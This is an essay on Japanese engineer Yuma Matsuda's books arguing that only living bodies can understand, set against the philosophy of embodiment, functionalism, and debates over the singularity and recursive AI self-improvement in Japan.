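# Yuma Matsuda's critique of AI and the singularity

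## Yuma Matsuda's career and books

Yuma Matsuda (松田雄馬, born 1982) is a Japanese engineer and author who worked as a researcher at the electronics company NEC and then wrote a series of books on what artificial intelligence is and what it lacks. Matsuda holds that only living bodies can be intelligent, and that a computer program, which is not alive, does not understand what it is doing, however well it calculates. Matsuda also rejects the singularity, a predicted point at which AI surpasses people and improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.

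Two other figures in the Japanese debate have similar names. Takuya Matsuda (松田卓也) popularised the idea of the singularity in Japan, and Yutaka Matsuo (松尾豊) is a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo.

### Career

Matsuda comes from Tokushima Prefecture and studied at Kyoto University, first in the engineering faculty's department of global engineering (地球工学科) and then for a master's degree in mathematical engineering at the Graduate School of Informatics. The author biography for *人工知能の哲学* (2017), Matsuda's first book on AI, also lists a doctorate in engineering but does not name the university.

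Matsuda went from Kyoto to NEC's central research laboratories, where the work included joint research with the MIT Media Lab. Matsuda also set up a project with Tohoku University on "brainware", computers modelled on the brain. Unlike many philosophers who doubt that machines can think, Matsuda had worked on hardware meant to borrow from the nervous system. This experience does not make the critique's philosophical premises true, but it makes ignorance of the engineering an unlikely explanation for them.

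Matsuda became independent around 2017. The National Diet Library's name record *松田, 雄馬, 1982-* (June 2017) lists Matsuda as the head of アイキュベータ (Aikyubēta), a small limited liability company. Terumasa Shimoyama, a co-founder who had also done research at NEC's central laboratories, dates the company's founding to 2017. In a biography in Shimoyama, Miki and Ito's *Python実践機械学習システム100本ノック* (2020), a textbook on machine learning systems, Shimoyama describes the work as research into new directions for AI, connected devices and information design, and attempts to commercialize them.

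Matsuda and Shimoyama also wrote a programming textbook with Takayuki Miki, whose title means roughly "Practical Data Analysis in Python: 100 Drills". The publisher promotes the book for covering "dirty data", the messy records that analysts meet at work and that beginners' books leave out. The first edition appeared in 2019, and by the end of 2020 the publisher claimed 20,000 readers. The second edition, Shimoyama, Matsuda and Miki (2022), *Python実践データ分析100本ノック 第2版*, opens with warm-up exercises on running a first program and using variables. The third, Shimoyama, Matsuda and Miki (2025), *Python実践データ分析100本ノック 第3版*, came out in October 2025.

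Matsuda has spent years teaching people to use some of the tools that AI relies on. This is consistent with criticizing AI, because a person can find a technique useful and still think that people misdescribe it or are about to trust it with the wrong things.

### The third AI boom in Japan

Matsuda's books came out during what Japanese writers call the third AI boom. The philosopher Minao Kukita explained the numbering to a government council on AI in November 2017. In the paper *人工知能の倫理* (2017) ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), Kukita dates the first boom to the 1950s and the second to the 1980s, and says that research went into a "winter" after each because results fell far short of expectations. The third grew out of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and rapid progress in chess, shogi and quiz games. Kukita thought it differed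 from the earlier two because AI now had practical uses in fields such as transport, medicine, child-rearing and policing.

The AI boom was already under way by the mid-2010s. Suzuki (2023), in *はじめに*, the preface to a book on the philosophy of AI, dates its start to about ten years earlier. In August 2015 the think tank NIRA asked five experts how AI would change the near future. The answers in NIRA's *人工知能の近未来* (2015) ("The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence") range from the mathematician Noriko Arai's warning that robots would replace office workers to Matsuo's view that Japan still had a chance in the race to develop AI. *はじめに* (2016), the preface to a book on the information society, is sceptical in tone and dates general talk of the singularity to 2015, the year SoftBank put its household robot Pepper on general sale.

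Skeptical books about AI also sold well. Arai (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks*, described the limits of AI, drawing partly on Arai's own experiment with a "robot" that could not solve the University of Tokyo's entrance examination questions. The book sold more than 300,000 copies in Japan. In the same year Toru Nishigaki published a more philosophical work, *AI genron*, whose subtitle means "the rule of God and human freedom". A review of it, *西垣通著『AI原論 神の支配と人間の自由』 講談社、2018年 (書評)* (2019), opens with the hopes of higher productivity and the fears of unemployment and a surveillance society that were common in those years. Matsuda was therefore one of several authors telling Japanese readers that the excitement went beyond what the science supported, but Matsuda's critique differs from the others by starting from life.

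### The three books

Matsuda's first book is 『人工知能の哲学 生命から紐解く知能の謎』 ("The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence: Unravelling the Riddle of Intelligence from Life"). Tokai University Press published the 232-page book in April 2017. The publisher's summary describes intelligence as elusive, takes life as the central point of view, and presents the book as a warning against building a society on AI.

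Matsuda's first chapter, "What is 'artificial intelligence'?", starts with the computer and the three AI booms rather than with life, then covers neural networks and learning, and then the nerve cells of the brain. A newcomer could follow that order, and the book seems to have reached ordinary readers as well as specialists, since at least eleven public libraries between Sapporo and Mie hold it. Librarians class it under artificial intelligence rather than philosophy, despite its title. Matsuda asks what intelligence is if living things, not computers, are the model for it.

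Matsuda published 『人工知能はなぜ椅子に座れないのか』 ("Why Can't Artificial Intelligence Sit on a Chair?") in 2018. His question has moved from what intelligence is to what a machine lacks, and he illustrates it with something any small child can do. The title probably means that a chair counts as a chair only for a creature with a body that can tire and sit down. Read literally, the question would be easy to answer, because an engineer can build a robot that lowers itself onto a seat.

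Matsuda's third book, *人工知能に未来を託せますか? 誕生と変遷から考える* ("Can We Entrust the Future to Artificial Intelligence? Thinking from Its Birth and Changes"), was published in June 2020 and has 228 pages. Its ISBN has the prefix of Iwanami Shoten, a Tokyo publisher known for serious non-fiction. The book addresses the social question of how much to leave to machines, which even someone who accepted that machines do not understand would still have to decide.

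The introduction, titled "Something Is Wrong: Unease as a Researcher and Engineer", covers mostly non-technical topics, including the growing uniformity of society, the "American frontier spirit", Japan's place in the world, and creativity. In 2020, Matsuda was thus also worried about the kind of society that adopts AI, and apparently about whose habits of thought come with it.

The history then begins in the first chapter, which traces AI back to seeds "born with civilisation" and goes from automatic calculation through thinking machines and the mechanisation of logical reasoning to neural networks and deep learning. The next heading is on the "period of disillusionment" (幻滅期), the usual Japanese term for the stage when a fashionable technology disappoints its admirers. The label was reasonable at the time. The Institute for Future Engineering's *次世代人工知能の構想Ⅰ* (2019) ("Concepts for Next-Generation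 Artificial Intelligence I"), published nine months earlier, was already examining ways to develop the third generation of AI further, including systems that can give grounds for their conclusions. The label would have been a poor forecast, because the large language models that brought AI to a mass public came soon afterwards.

The chapter closes with "the true nature of intelligence" and "the property of being fooled" (騙される性質). The second phrase could refer to people seeing a mind in a machine that has none, or to perceptual illusions in humans. Either reading would fit Matsuda's view that intelligence is easy to misjudge from the outside.

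### The terms of the debate

The disagreement behind all three books is as old as the field of AI. The organisers of the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, from which AI took its name, began from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". According to the overview chapter *Philosophy of AI*, this implied a research programme in which researchers treat thinking as rule-based computation on symbols, write the rules into a program, and test the theory by running the program. The same program can run on different kinds of hardware, so the theory does not depend on what the machine is made of. Anyone who ties intelligence to living bodies has to reject that conclusion.

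*Weak AI* is a program that performs tasks as if it were intelligent, with no claim that it has a mind. A chess program that beats the world champion is still weak AI, because "weak" doesn't refer to how well it plays.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle gave the name *strong AI* to the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands. Suppose a program is given a short story about a customer who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Someone asks whether the customer ate the hamburger, and the program answers no. A believer in strong AI would say that a program of the right kind has understood the story. Searle discussed a similar case and thought the program had only manipulated symbols.

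*General AI* is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, whether or not it understands them. A single system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a piece of software and teach algebra would meet much of this definition. Morioka (2019), in *人工知能と現代哲学* ("Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy"), cites a more demanding view from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who expects general AI to have language, creativity and emotion as well as reasoning and perception. Morioka considers this close to what Searle meant by strong AI.

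It is better to distinguish general AI from strong AI when judging Matsuda's argument. General AI is a matter of performance, which people can test, while strong AI concerns what, if anything, goes on behind that performance. A machine could in principle do everything a lawyer or a mathematician does and still understand nothing, in which case general AI would exist but strong AI would remain false. Matsuda therefore needs a further premise to argue from machines' lack of understanding that they will fail at any particular task.

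The *frame problem* is the difficulty of making a machine pick out what matters in a situation without checking everything. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a problem in logic. For example, when a robot moves a cup from a table to a shelf, one rule gives the cup's new position. The robot cannot deduce from that rule that the cup is still white or that the door is still shut, so the programmer has to add a rule for every pairing of an action with a fact it doesn't change. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the robot would need nearly 100,000 rules. The programmer can't just tell the robot to assume that nothing else changes, because a spoon standing in the cup moves with it.

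Logicians later found compact ways to write such rules. Philosophers took up the broader question of how the robot could know that the spoon is worth thinking about and the colour of the door is not. People seem to do this without going through a list.

Some AI researchers in Japan had drawn conclusions from this before Matsuda published anything on the subject, so the general direction of his thinking was already familiar within the profession. Hideyuki Nakashima of Future University Hakodate presented *身体性の無い知を考える* ("Disembodied Intelligence – Is It Possible?") at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (Nakashima, 2013). He used the frame problem to argue that intelligence cannot exist apart from the environment it operates in, and treated the bodily character of intelligence as so obvious that an AI researcher might have nothing left to add.

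The *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is the question of how symbols in a machine could mean things in the world and not only refer to other symbols. Harnad compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Similarly, a person who knows no Japanese and looks up 椅子, the word for chair, in a Japanese dictionary finds only more characters. Looking those up leads to still more, and the person could search the whole dictionary without learning what 椅子 refers to.

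## Why Matsuda holds that understanding needs a living body

Unlike a program, a learner with only a Japanese dictionary could get beyond its definitions by walking over to a 椅子 (chair) and sitting on it. The program's inability to do this is probably the point of the title of Matsuda's 2018 book.

### The chair argument

Four premises would connect the title to Matsuda's thesis about living bodies. This argument is a reconstruction that draws on earlier philosophers and psychologists who reasoned similarly.

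1. A chair is something a body can sit on, whatever its shape.
2. Seeing a thing as a chair therefore depends on the perceiver's body and needs.
3. Only a living thing has needs of its own.
4. An AI system is not alive, so it has no needs of its own.

It follows that an AI system does not grasp what a chair is, even if it labels every chair in a photograph correctly.

Matsuda had worked on the rival idea, that a machine can recognise things by their shape. *General shape recognition using contour representation with coarse to fine structure* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Yano, 2012), written at NEC, started from the theory that human vision represents a shape by its curvature, or how sharply the outline bends at each point. Programs built on that theory had trouble when part of the object was hidden, only a rough outline was available, or the shape was geometrically transformed. Matsuda and colleagues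 used a description that runs from coarse structure to fine. Such a program might recognise a chair half hidden behind a table, but its output would describe only the chair's outline, not its use for sitting.

Masafumi Yano of Tohoku University, the third author, also studied how living systems cope with unpredictable surroundings. Yano may have helped draw Matsuda's attention to life, although a joint paper on contours is weak evidence of this.

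### Perceiving with a body

The American psychologist James Gibson gave the first two premises their best-known form. He coined the word *affordance* for what a thing lets a particular creature do. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he wrote that a surface affords sitting if it is flat, level, rigid, large enough and about knee-high. Knee height depends on the person, so a bench that an adult can sit on may be something a toddler has to climb.

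Experiments support this. Leonard Mark (1987) asked people to judge the highest surface they could sit on, then had them wear blocks that raised their feet by 10 centimetres. Their judgments were inaccurate at first but improved after some standing and moving on the blocks, even without practice at sitting. The seats had not changed, so the improvement must have come from what people had learned about their own altered bodies.

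In the 1930s, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll had made the broader claim that every animal lives in its own world (*Umwelt*), made up of the things that matter to it. He illustrated this with pictures of one room as a person, a dog and a fly would each perceive it. The seats and food still mean something to the dog, but the bookcase doesn't, and to the fly nearly everything is just a surface to walk on.

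Takahashi (2001), in *環境に＜応答＞する身体* ("The Body That Responds to Its Environment"), takes up the same theme in Japanese philosophy. Takahashi denies both that a living thing is a machine that reacts accurately to stimuli and that its brain assembles stimuli into a picture of the world. One example is Charles Darwin's earthworms, which have almost no specialised sense organs. Darwin found that when worms plugged their burrows with lime leaves, they pulled in about four out of five by the pointed tip, the end that goes in most easily. When he gave them paper triangles, which worms don't meet in nature, they still favoured the sharpest corner. They were probably responding to the need to close their burrows rather than applying a theory of triangles.

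The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since the 1960s, in debates about AI, that the body matters to intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that anyone who thinks a program can capture intelligent behaviour has to explain that behaviour without mentioning the body, since computers don't have one. He traced this neglect of the body to a tradition from Plato to Descartes that treats it as an obstacle to reason.

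Dreyfus even used chairs as an example, in an introduction to the 1979 edition. He was replying to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who had proposed giving computers structured descriptions of typical objects. Dreyfus said that chairs are equipment for sitting only because people tire, their bodies bend in a certain way, and they have tables, lamps and lectures to attend. He added that chairs would be no use to us if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, and he also gave the example of traditional Japan, where people sat on the floor. The core of the chair argument is therefore about forty years older than Matsuda's book, whether or not Matsuda took it from Dreyfus.

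### A tree stump, a doll's chair and a broken chair

A tree stump supports the argument. It has no legs or back, yet a tired walker sees at once that they can sit on it. A program that had learned only the usual shapes of chairs would miss this. Still, most people would call the stump a seat and hesitate to call it a chair, so being suitable for sitting is not quite enough to make something a chair.

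A doll's chair presents the reverse difficulty. Everyone calls it a chair, though no adult and few children can sit on it. The doll's body doesn't explain this, because a doll doesn't tire, and the child who seats it at a tea party is pretending that it does. The perceiver is applying an idea of sitting to a body other than their own.

A chair with a missing leg is a problem for any account based only on what a thing offers now. It would tip over under anyone's weight, but people still call it a broken chair, which implies that it ought to hold someone. A wobbly stump isn't broken in this sense, because nobody made it for sitting.

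These cases suggest a better first premise, that a chair is a thing people make for sitting or treat as being for sitting. This moves the argument away from Gibson, for whom the deciding factor is the fit between a body and a surface, and closer to Dreyfus, who also cared about customs and purposes. It doesn't hurt Matsuda's conclusion, since machines are said to lack purposes.

The second premise needs more revision. People often understand what things offer to bodies unlike their own. A carpenter can build a perch for a parrot, and someone whose spinal condition has always prevented sitting can know what chairs are for. But one plausibly must have *some* needs to understand what a need is. A being that had never lacked anything might learn that people sit down when tired and still not understand the point of sitting. The argument then depends mostly on the claim that needs require life.

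### Programs and robots that look for seats

Engineers have built programs that apply the first premise literally. In *What Makes a Chair a Chair?* (2011), Grabner, Gall and Van Gool gave a computer a three-dimensional model of a scene and a model of a seated human figure. The program tried the figure in different places and learned which places would support it. After training on only a few chairs, it also found benches and sofas, which look different but serve the same purpose. The researchers used this method to supplement recognition by appearance.

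Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2020), in *Is That a Chair?*, added physics. Their program drops a jointed human body onto an object in simulation and checks whether the body ends up sitting. It tries the object in various orientations, so it can also work out which way up a chair should go. When the systems were not told which way was up, the program, with only 30 training models, beat deep learning methods that relied on appearance and needed far more data. In a follow-up, *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (2022), Wu and colleagues had a robot examine unfamiliar chairs, simulate sitting on them, and place a teddy bear on them.

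These results are good evidence that a chair is easier to find by its use than by its shape. But they count against the claim that the perceiver must have the right body, because neither program could sit. Each had a description of a body that could, which was enough for this task. The programs also detect whether an object is fit for sitting rather than whether it is a chair, so they should accept the stump and reject the chair with a missing leg.

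Matsuda's side could fairly reply that the machine worked out where a person could sit, but the programmers chose both the human figure and the act of sitting. Nothing in the software made sitting more interesting than, say, balancing the object on its head, so the reason for wanting to know came entirely from people.

Later robots can do much more. In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about physical space. Shown a coffee mug, it can work out a two-finger grasp on the handle and a safe path for the hand. A month later the company Physical Intelligence published *π0.5*, which describes robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket. To do this, a robot has to connect objects with their uses in rooms that nobody has described to it in advance.

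The reply about borrowed purposes still applies, but it now counts less against the machines. The robots learned what things are for from human demonstrations and other data, not from a rule written for each object, and a child also learns from other people that a sink is for dishes. If learning a purpose from others disqualified a robot's knowledge, it would also disqualify much of what children know. The remaining difference is that the child will eventually want clean dishes for its own use.

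### Why life might be the source of needs

In *Incarnation*, an interview about whether AI needs a body, Wolfendale separates two positions that people often conflate. Vitalists think that living matter is special, or that more abstract features of life are, such as organic unity or the capacity to evolve. The other group draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. The chair argument combines a phenomenological account of chairs with an account of needs that is vitalist in Wolfendale's broad sense. A person can accept the account of chairs and reject the account of needs, which is roughly the position of an engineer who wants to give AI a robot body.

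The philosopher Hans Jonas offered the most developed defence of the claim about needs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy*, a survey of what philosophy can say about machine intelligence, Morioka (2023) discusses Jonas alongside Heidegger and research on slime mould. The slime mould research is useful for considering Matsuda's thesis because slime moulds are alive but have no brains, so anyone who locates intelligence in life has to decide whether they are intelligent.

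Jonas began with metabolism. A stone persists by keeping the same matter, but an organism must continually replace its matter or die. Because it has to keep itself in existence from moment to moment, whatever helps or hinders it is good or bad *for it*. On this view, even a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a stake in the outcome. Jonas also distinguished between having a purpose and serving one. A homing torpedo corrects its course towards a ship, but the purpose belongs to the people who fired it.

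In *Intelligence as a human life form*, Ferraris (2024) similarly denies that current AI is true intelligence. He considers it a tool, like many earlier ones that served human intelligence and its objectives. The astrophysicist Adam Frank, in *Why organisms are more than machines*, also starts from the contrast with inert matter, asking why a rock does nothing while even the simplest cell works relentlessly to stay alive.

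A robot vacuum cleaner is a good test of Jonas's view because it returns to its dock when its battery runs low, much as a hungry animal looks for food. Jonas could answer that if the vacuum never reaches the dock, it only stops, and someone can charge it a month later, whereas a starved mouse decays and nobody can revive it.

But some living things can also stop and start again. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out, nearly halt their metabolism for years and revive when wet. Clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them later. A defender of Jonas can answer that an active tardigrade, unlike an active vacuum cleaner, must maintain itself. That difference is real, but Jonas shows how needs could arise from metabolism without demonstrating that only this kind of self-maintenance can give a thing something to care about.

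Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, tried to draw a practical consequence from the difference. They argue that general intelligence requires an agent to discover new affordances in pursuit of its goals. Nobody can list every use of an object. For example, an engine block can hold down papers, and its corner can crack a coconut. They conclude that an algorithm cannot find new uses as organisms can, because it works within possibilities that someone defined in advance.

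The argument is stronger than simply appealing to life because it makes a prediction. It also fits the chair-finding programs, which will never discover that a chair can prop open a door. Its weak step is inferring that new items can't be found because no complete list of them exists. A short program can keep producing prime numbers without storing a list of them. Roli and colleagues would answer that uses, unlike primes, don't form a well-defined set, which is probably true. But this is equally true for people, who still find new uses without surveying all of them.

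The evidence goes against at least the simple form of this prediction. Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots did better on average, although the best human answers matched or exceeded theirs. One can object that naming a use is easier than noticing one while handling an object. The limit would then lie in perception and practice, which is a weaker claim than saying that algorithms as such are limited.

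### The functionalist reply

Functionalists reject the premise about life. They hold that whether a system understands depends on what it does, including how its internal states work together. Its material doesn't matter as long as it can support those functions. Similarly, a device that filtered blood and regulated its salts as a kidney does would be doing a kidney's work, even if it contained no living cells.

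Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is a prominent defender of this view. In an essay for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, he objects to critics who want scare quotes around words such as "learning" and "understanding" when people apply them to neural networks. He says that, at the extreme, these critics hold that nothing a model does could make it intelligent. His objection applies to the chair argument, whose conclusion stays the same however well a robot handles chairs. Someone who accepts that argument can't cite a machine's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't understand, because they would reach the same conclusion about a machine that made none.

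Antikythera's *Glossary* for his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) defines an agent simply as "An entity who/that does or acts". Jonas would say that this definition leaves out the important part, which is whether the outcome matters to the entity.

Agüera y Arcas goes further and treats life itself as a kind of computation. In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with random strings of 64 bytes. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. Although nothing rewarded copying, strings that copied themselves appeared in many runs and took over the soup. If reproduction can begin this way, the line between living and computing looks less absolute than the chair argument requires. But Jonas built his case on a different feature of life, which is that living things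 must act to keep existing. The strings don't have to, because the laboratory supplies the electricity and a string that isn't picked stays where it is.

Opponents of functionalism often point out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculation does produce the sum. So the dispute is about whether understanding is more like weather or arithmetic. Recognising that a stump will hold a walker seems closer to arithmetic, since a correct answer is correct whoever computes it, while wanting to sit down seems closer to weather. The chair argument is persuasive partly because it treats the recognition and the desire as one thing, but a machine might well have the recognition without the desire.

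In *AIについての追記* ("A Postscript on AI"), Konno (2026) advises prospective graduate students at the University of Tokyo on learning mathematics. He says that people, because they are born as living things, have to work through mathematics with their own hands. Someone who had never solved a simple equation would struggle to understand what solving one means, even though machines have long solved them perfectly. In his view, AI can strengthen this bodily experience but not replace it. Yet he judges understanding by whether a student can explain every line to another person without notes, and he thinks it matters little whether the student learned such details from a book or from AI.

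Konno is writing about students and doesn't apply the test to machines. A functionalist might ask why not, since a machine can also explain a proof line by line. Matsuda could best reply that explanation is only a sign of understanding, and that it is reliable in people because they usually can't explain what they haven't worked through. A machine's explanation could have another cause. This is a reasonable caution, but it doesn't show that the machine fails to understand.

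### A body without life

On Matsuda's thesis, putting an AI system into a robot would not be enough for it to understand. The robot could sit, and it could use its own body to perceive, learning from its joints which seats suit it. But it would not be alive, and any interest in sitting would come from its makers.

Man and Damasio (2019) propose machines that come closer. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they suggest building robots from soft, vulnerable materials and having them monitor and regulate their own condition. A puncture would threaten the robot's ability to keep operating, so the robot would act to prevent one. By Jonas's standard this is an improvement on the vacuum cleaner, but the robot can still have its parts replaced and doesn't have to rebuild itself to survive. It might therefore satisfy someone who thinks needs come from having something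 to lose, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks they come from metabolism.

Matsuda's thesis excludes intelligence only in things that are not alive, so it doesn't rule out intelligence in living things that people have made. In 2020 Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard reported on "xenobots", tiny moving clusters of frog skin and heart cells. A computer program had designed their shapes, and the researchers assembled them by hand. Although people made xenobots for a purpose, they metabolise and die, so one can't object that they aren't alive. If a descendant of xenobots could one day solve problems as people do, Matsuda's thesis would give no reason to deny that it understood them.

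## Why Matsuda doubts general AI and the singularity

Matsuda's thesis about living bodies concerns understanding, but the singularity is a forecast of AI performance. To use the thesis to deny the singularity, Matsuda has to show that reaching the predicted performance requires understanding at some point.

### Good's machine and Kurzweil's date

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave people far behind, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

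In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) split the argument for the singularity into steps that one can doubt separately. The steps are that people build AI about as intelligent as themselves, that this leads to AI more intelligent than any person, and that repeating the process leads to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

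The repetition works only if the gains don't dwindle. Suppose the first design takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so that any number of generations fit into 24 months. If the first redesign makes the machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the improvements never stop, but the machine levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Good's argument doesn't settle whether AI research would speed up or yield dwindling gains like these, so one can doubt the singularity without holding any view about life.

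In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He based these dates on a "law of accelerating returns", which extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) to technology in general.

The physicist Takuya Matsuda explained this law to Japanese readers in *技術的特異点* (2012) ("The Technological Singularity"), a short article for a science museum. He gave the doubling time in Moore's law as one to two years. Doubling every two years from 2012 to 2045 multiplies the starting figure by about 93,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 8.6 billion.

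### The singularity in Japan

Takuya Matsuda called Kurzweil's theory extremely optimistic and compared it with a pessimistic one, that the earth can't support ten billion people living as Americans, Europeans and Japanese do. *2045年問題* (2014) ("The 2045 Problem"), his paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, opens with the same comparison. He argues that fossil fuels made humanity rich and that resources will run out within decades. He then gives Kurzweil's forecast that AI will be conscious by about 2029 and surpass humankind around 2045, after which nobody can predict human history.

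Tetsuzo Matsumoto, a former vice-president of SoftBank's mobile business, went further in a 2018 talk, *シンギュラリティーの到来に如何に備えるべきか* ("How Should We Prepare for the Coming of the Singularity?"). He was convinced that the current wave of AI, unlike earlier booms, was real and would lead to the singularity. He said that one wrong step with AI could destroy humanity, but that nuclear weapons or runaway biotechnology would destroy it anyway if things went on as they were. The talk accompanied his book, whose title means "The Day AI Becomes God".

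Both men thus presented the singularity partly as a way out of a catastrophe that people couldn't avoid by themselves. The title of Yuma Matsuda's third book, *Can We Entrust the Future to Artificial Intelligence?*, could be read as a question to such writers, whether or not he had them in mind. If the singularity isn't coming, it can't harm people, but it can't save them either, and they have to deal with the fuel and the weapons themselves.

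The idea spread quickly. The Information Processing Society of Japan ran a New Year feature, "Only 30 Years until the Singularity?", which opened with an article on the *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (2014). The following November, *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), in the advertising company Dentsu's magazine Dentsu-ho, reported that recognition of the number 2045 had grown rapidly within the past year or so.

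People used the word "singularity" more loosely as it spread. In a paper on life after work, Yasutaka Ueda defined it as the point when AI exceeds human abilities and placed it in 2030. His model for life after that point was *Osomatsu-san*, an animated comedy about six unemployed adult brothers. Ueda also cited a survey by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in which, he wrote, only 10 per cent of AI researchers said the singularity would never come. But the survey's questions were mainly about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Such machines would be general AI, which could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

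The term "singularity" is still vague. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and Tesla, said that the singularity had arrived or was under way, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody knows what the word means. His complaint is fair, and it also applies to denials. "The singularity will not come" could mean that AI will never match people across the board, that it will never improve itself explosively, or that it will never be conscious, and an argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

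### Computing power and understanding

Two arguments would support Matsuda's rejection of the singularity. One is reconstructed from the thesis about life and the other from the outline of the third book, so Matsuda may put them differently or rely on other arguments.

Matsuda's argument from life is that existing programs are weak AI, and more computing power will never turn them into strong AI. A faster computer lets them do more calculation, but calculation gives them no needs and therefore no understanding. Matsuda concludes that the singularity won't come.

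The last step doesn't follow, because Good's argument requires a machine to design better machines but doesn't require it to have a mind. Chalmers anticipated this objection and answered that systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent. Google DeepMind provided a small example in 2025, when it used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, to speed up one of the calculations used in training Google's Gemini models. The new code ran that calculation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself used Gemini models, so an AI system had helped to improve the process that produces its successors. The 1 per cent reduction is far from an intelligence explosion, but it didn't depend on whether anything in AlphaEvolve understood its purpose.

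The argument from life may have looked stronger in Japan because of how people there explained the terms. In his 2012 article, Takuya Matsuda divided AI into weak AI, which serves special purposes, and strong AI, which is conscious. This division combines two distinctions, special-purpose versus general and unconscious versus conscious, and so leaves no place for a system that is general but not conscious. Morioka, too, placed general AI close to Searle's strong AI. If those are the only two kinds, ruling out conscious machines seems to rule out general ones as well. The argument is at least relevant to Takuya Matsuda's version of the forecast, which includes conscious AI by 2029. It does not refute the forecast for 2045, which could come true even if the one for 2029 does not.

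A related but different claim is that more computing power can't turn a special-purpose program into a general one. This claim is about performance, and it was true of older programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have played better chess on faster hardware, but it could not have translated a letter on any hardware.

Language models changed that. In May 2020, within weeks of the release of Matsuda's third book, OpenAI described GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict the next piece of a text. Given a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic. The largest version, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit additions. A version with 13 billion, built in the same way, got two-digit additions right only about half the time. Most of the difference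 came from size and the extra computation it requires. Later systems also needed new training methods, but computing power did much more to make programs general than a sceptic in 2020 had reason to expect.

Kurzweil had already accepted the objection that fast calculation alone doesn't produce intelligence. He expected engineers to develop the necessary software by studying how the brain works, but the software that succeeded drew less on brain research than he had predicted.

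Matsuda could repair the argument by adding the premise that some of the work needed for self-improvement requires understanding. The best candidate is choosing what to work on. A researcher who improves AI has to notice which of a hundred strange results deserves a month of attention, and perhaps only a being to whom things matter can do this reliably. The premise would turn a claim about minds into a testable prediction that AI will fail at particular tasks.

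*シンギュラリティ：微動だにせず* (roughly, "The Singularity: Not Budging an Inch"), published in the Information Processing Society's magazine in 2015, makes the related argument that machines can compete with people and take their work where there is a single measure of value, as in shogi, where one player wins. When two people taste the same grilled saury, each has their own sensation and neither is better, so in this view it is meaningless to talk of a machine overtaking people at tasting.

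The argument seems right about tasting fish. It is weaker against Good's machine, because AI research has many single measures, such as a program's speed, error rate and training cost. A machine could improve all of these without reaching the region where comparison stops making sense. Choosing which measures are worth improving is harder to score, and there the argument supports the premise Matsuda needs.

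### A history of promises

A reader could draw from the third book's history of AI, which includes a period of disillusionment, the simple argument that AI researchers have promised human-like machines several times and failed each time, so the singularity is probably another such promise.

There is plenty of evidence for the first half. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important mathematical theorem, and compose music that critics took seriously. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1968. The machine Good expected in the twentieth century didn't appear either. Japan's Fifth Generation project, on which the government spent more than 50 billion yen between 1982 and 1992, was also a disappointment.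 It produced computers specialised for logical inference, but they were little used outside the project.

In *人工知能、ロボット、知性* (2013) ("Artificial Intelligence, Robots, Intellect"), Kukita distinguished people who build AI as a useful tool from those who want something with an intellect like ours or greater. Kukita thought the tools had become ordinary technology and were improving daily, while the human-like machines were hardly closer to what the early researchers expected. This is a better reading of the history than a plain list of failures, and it was a reasonable judgment in 2013.

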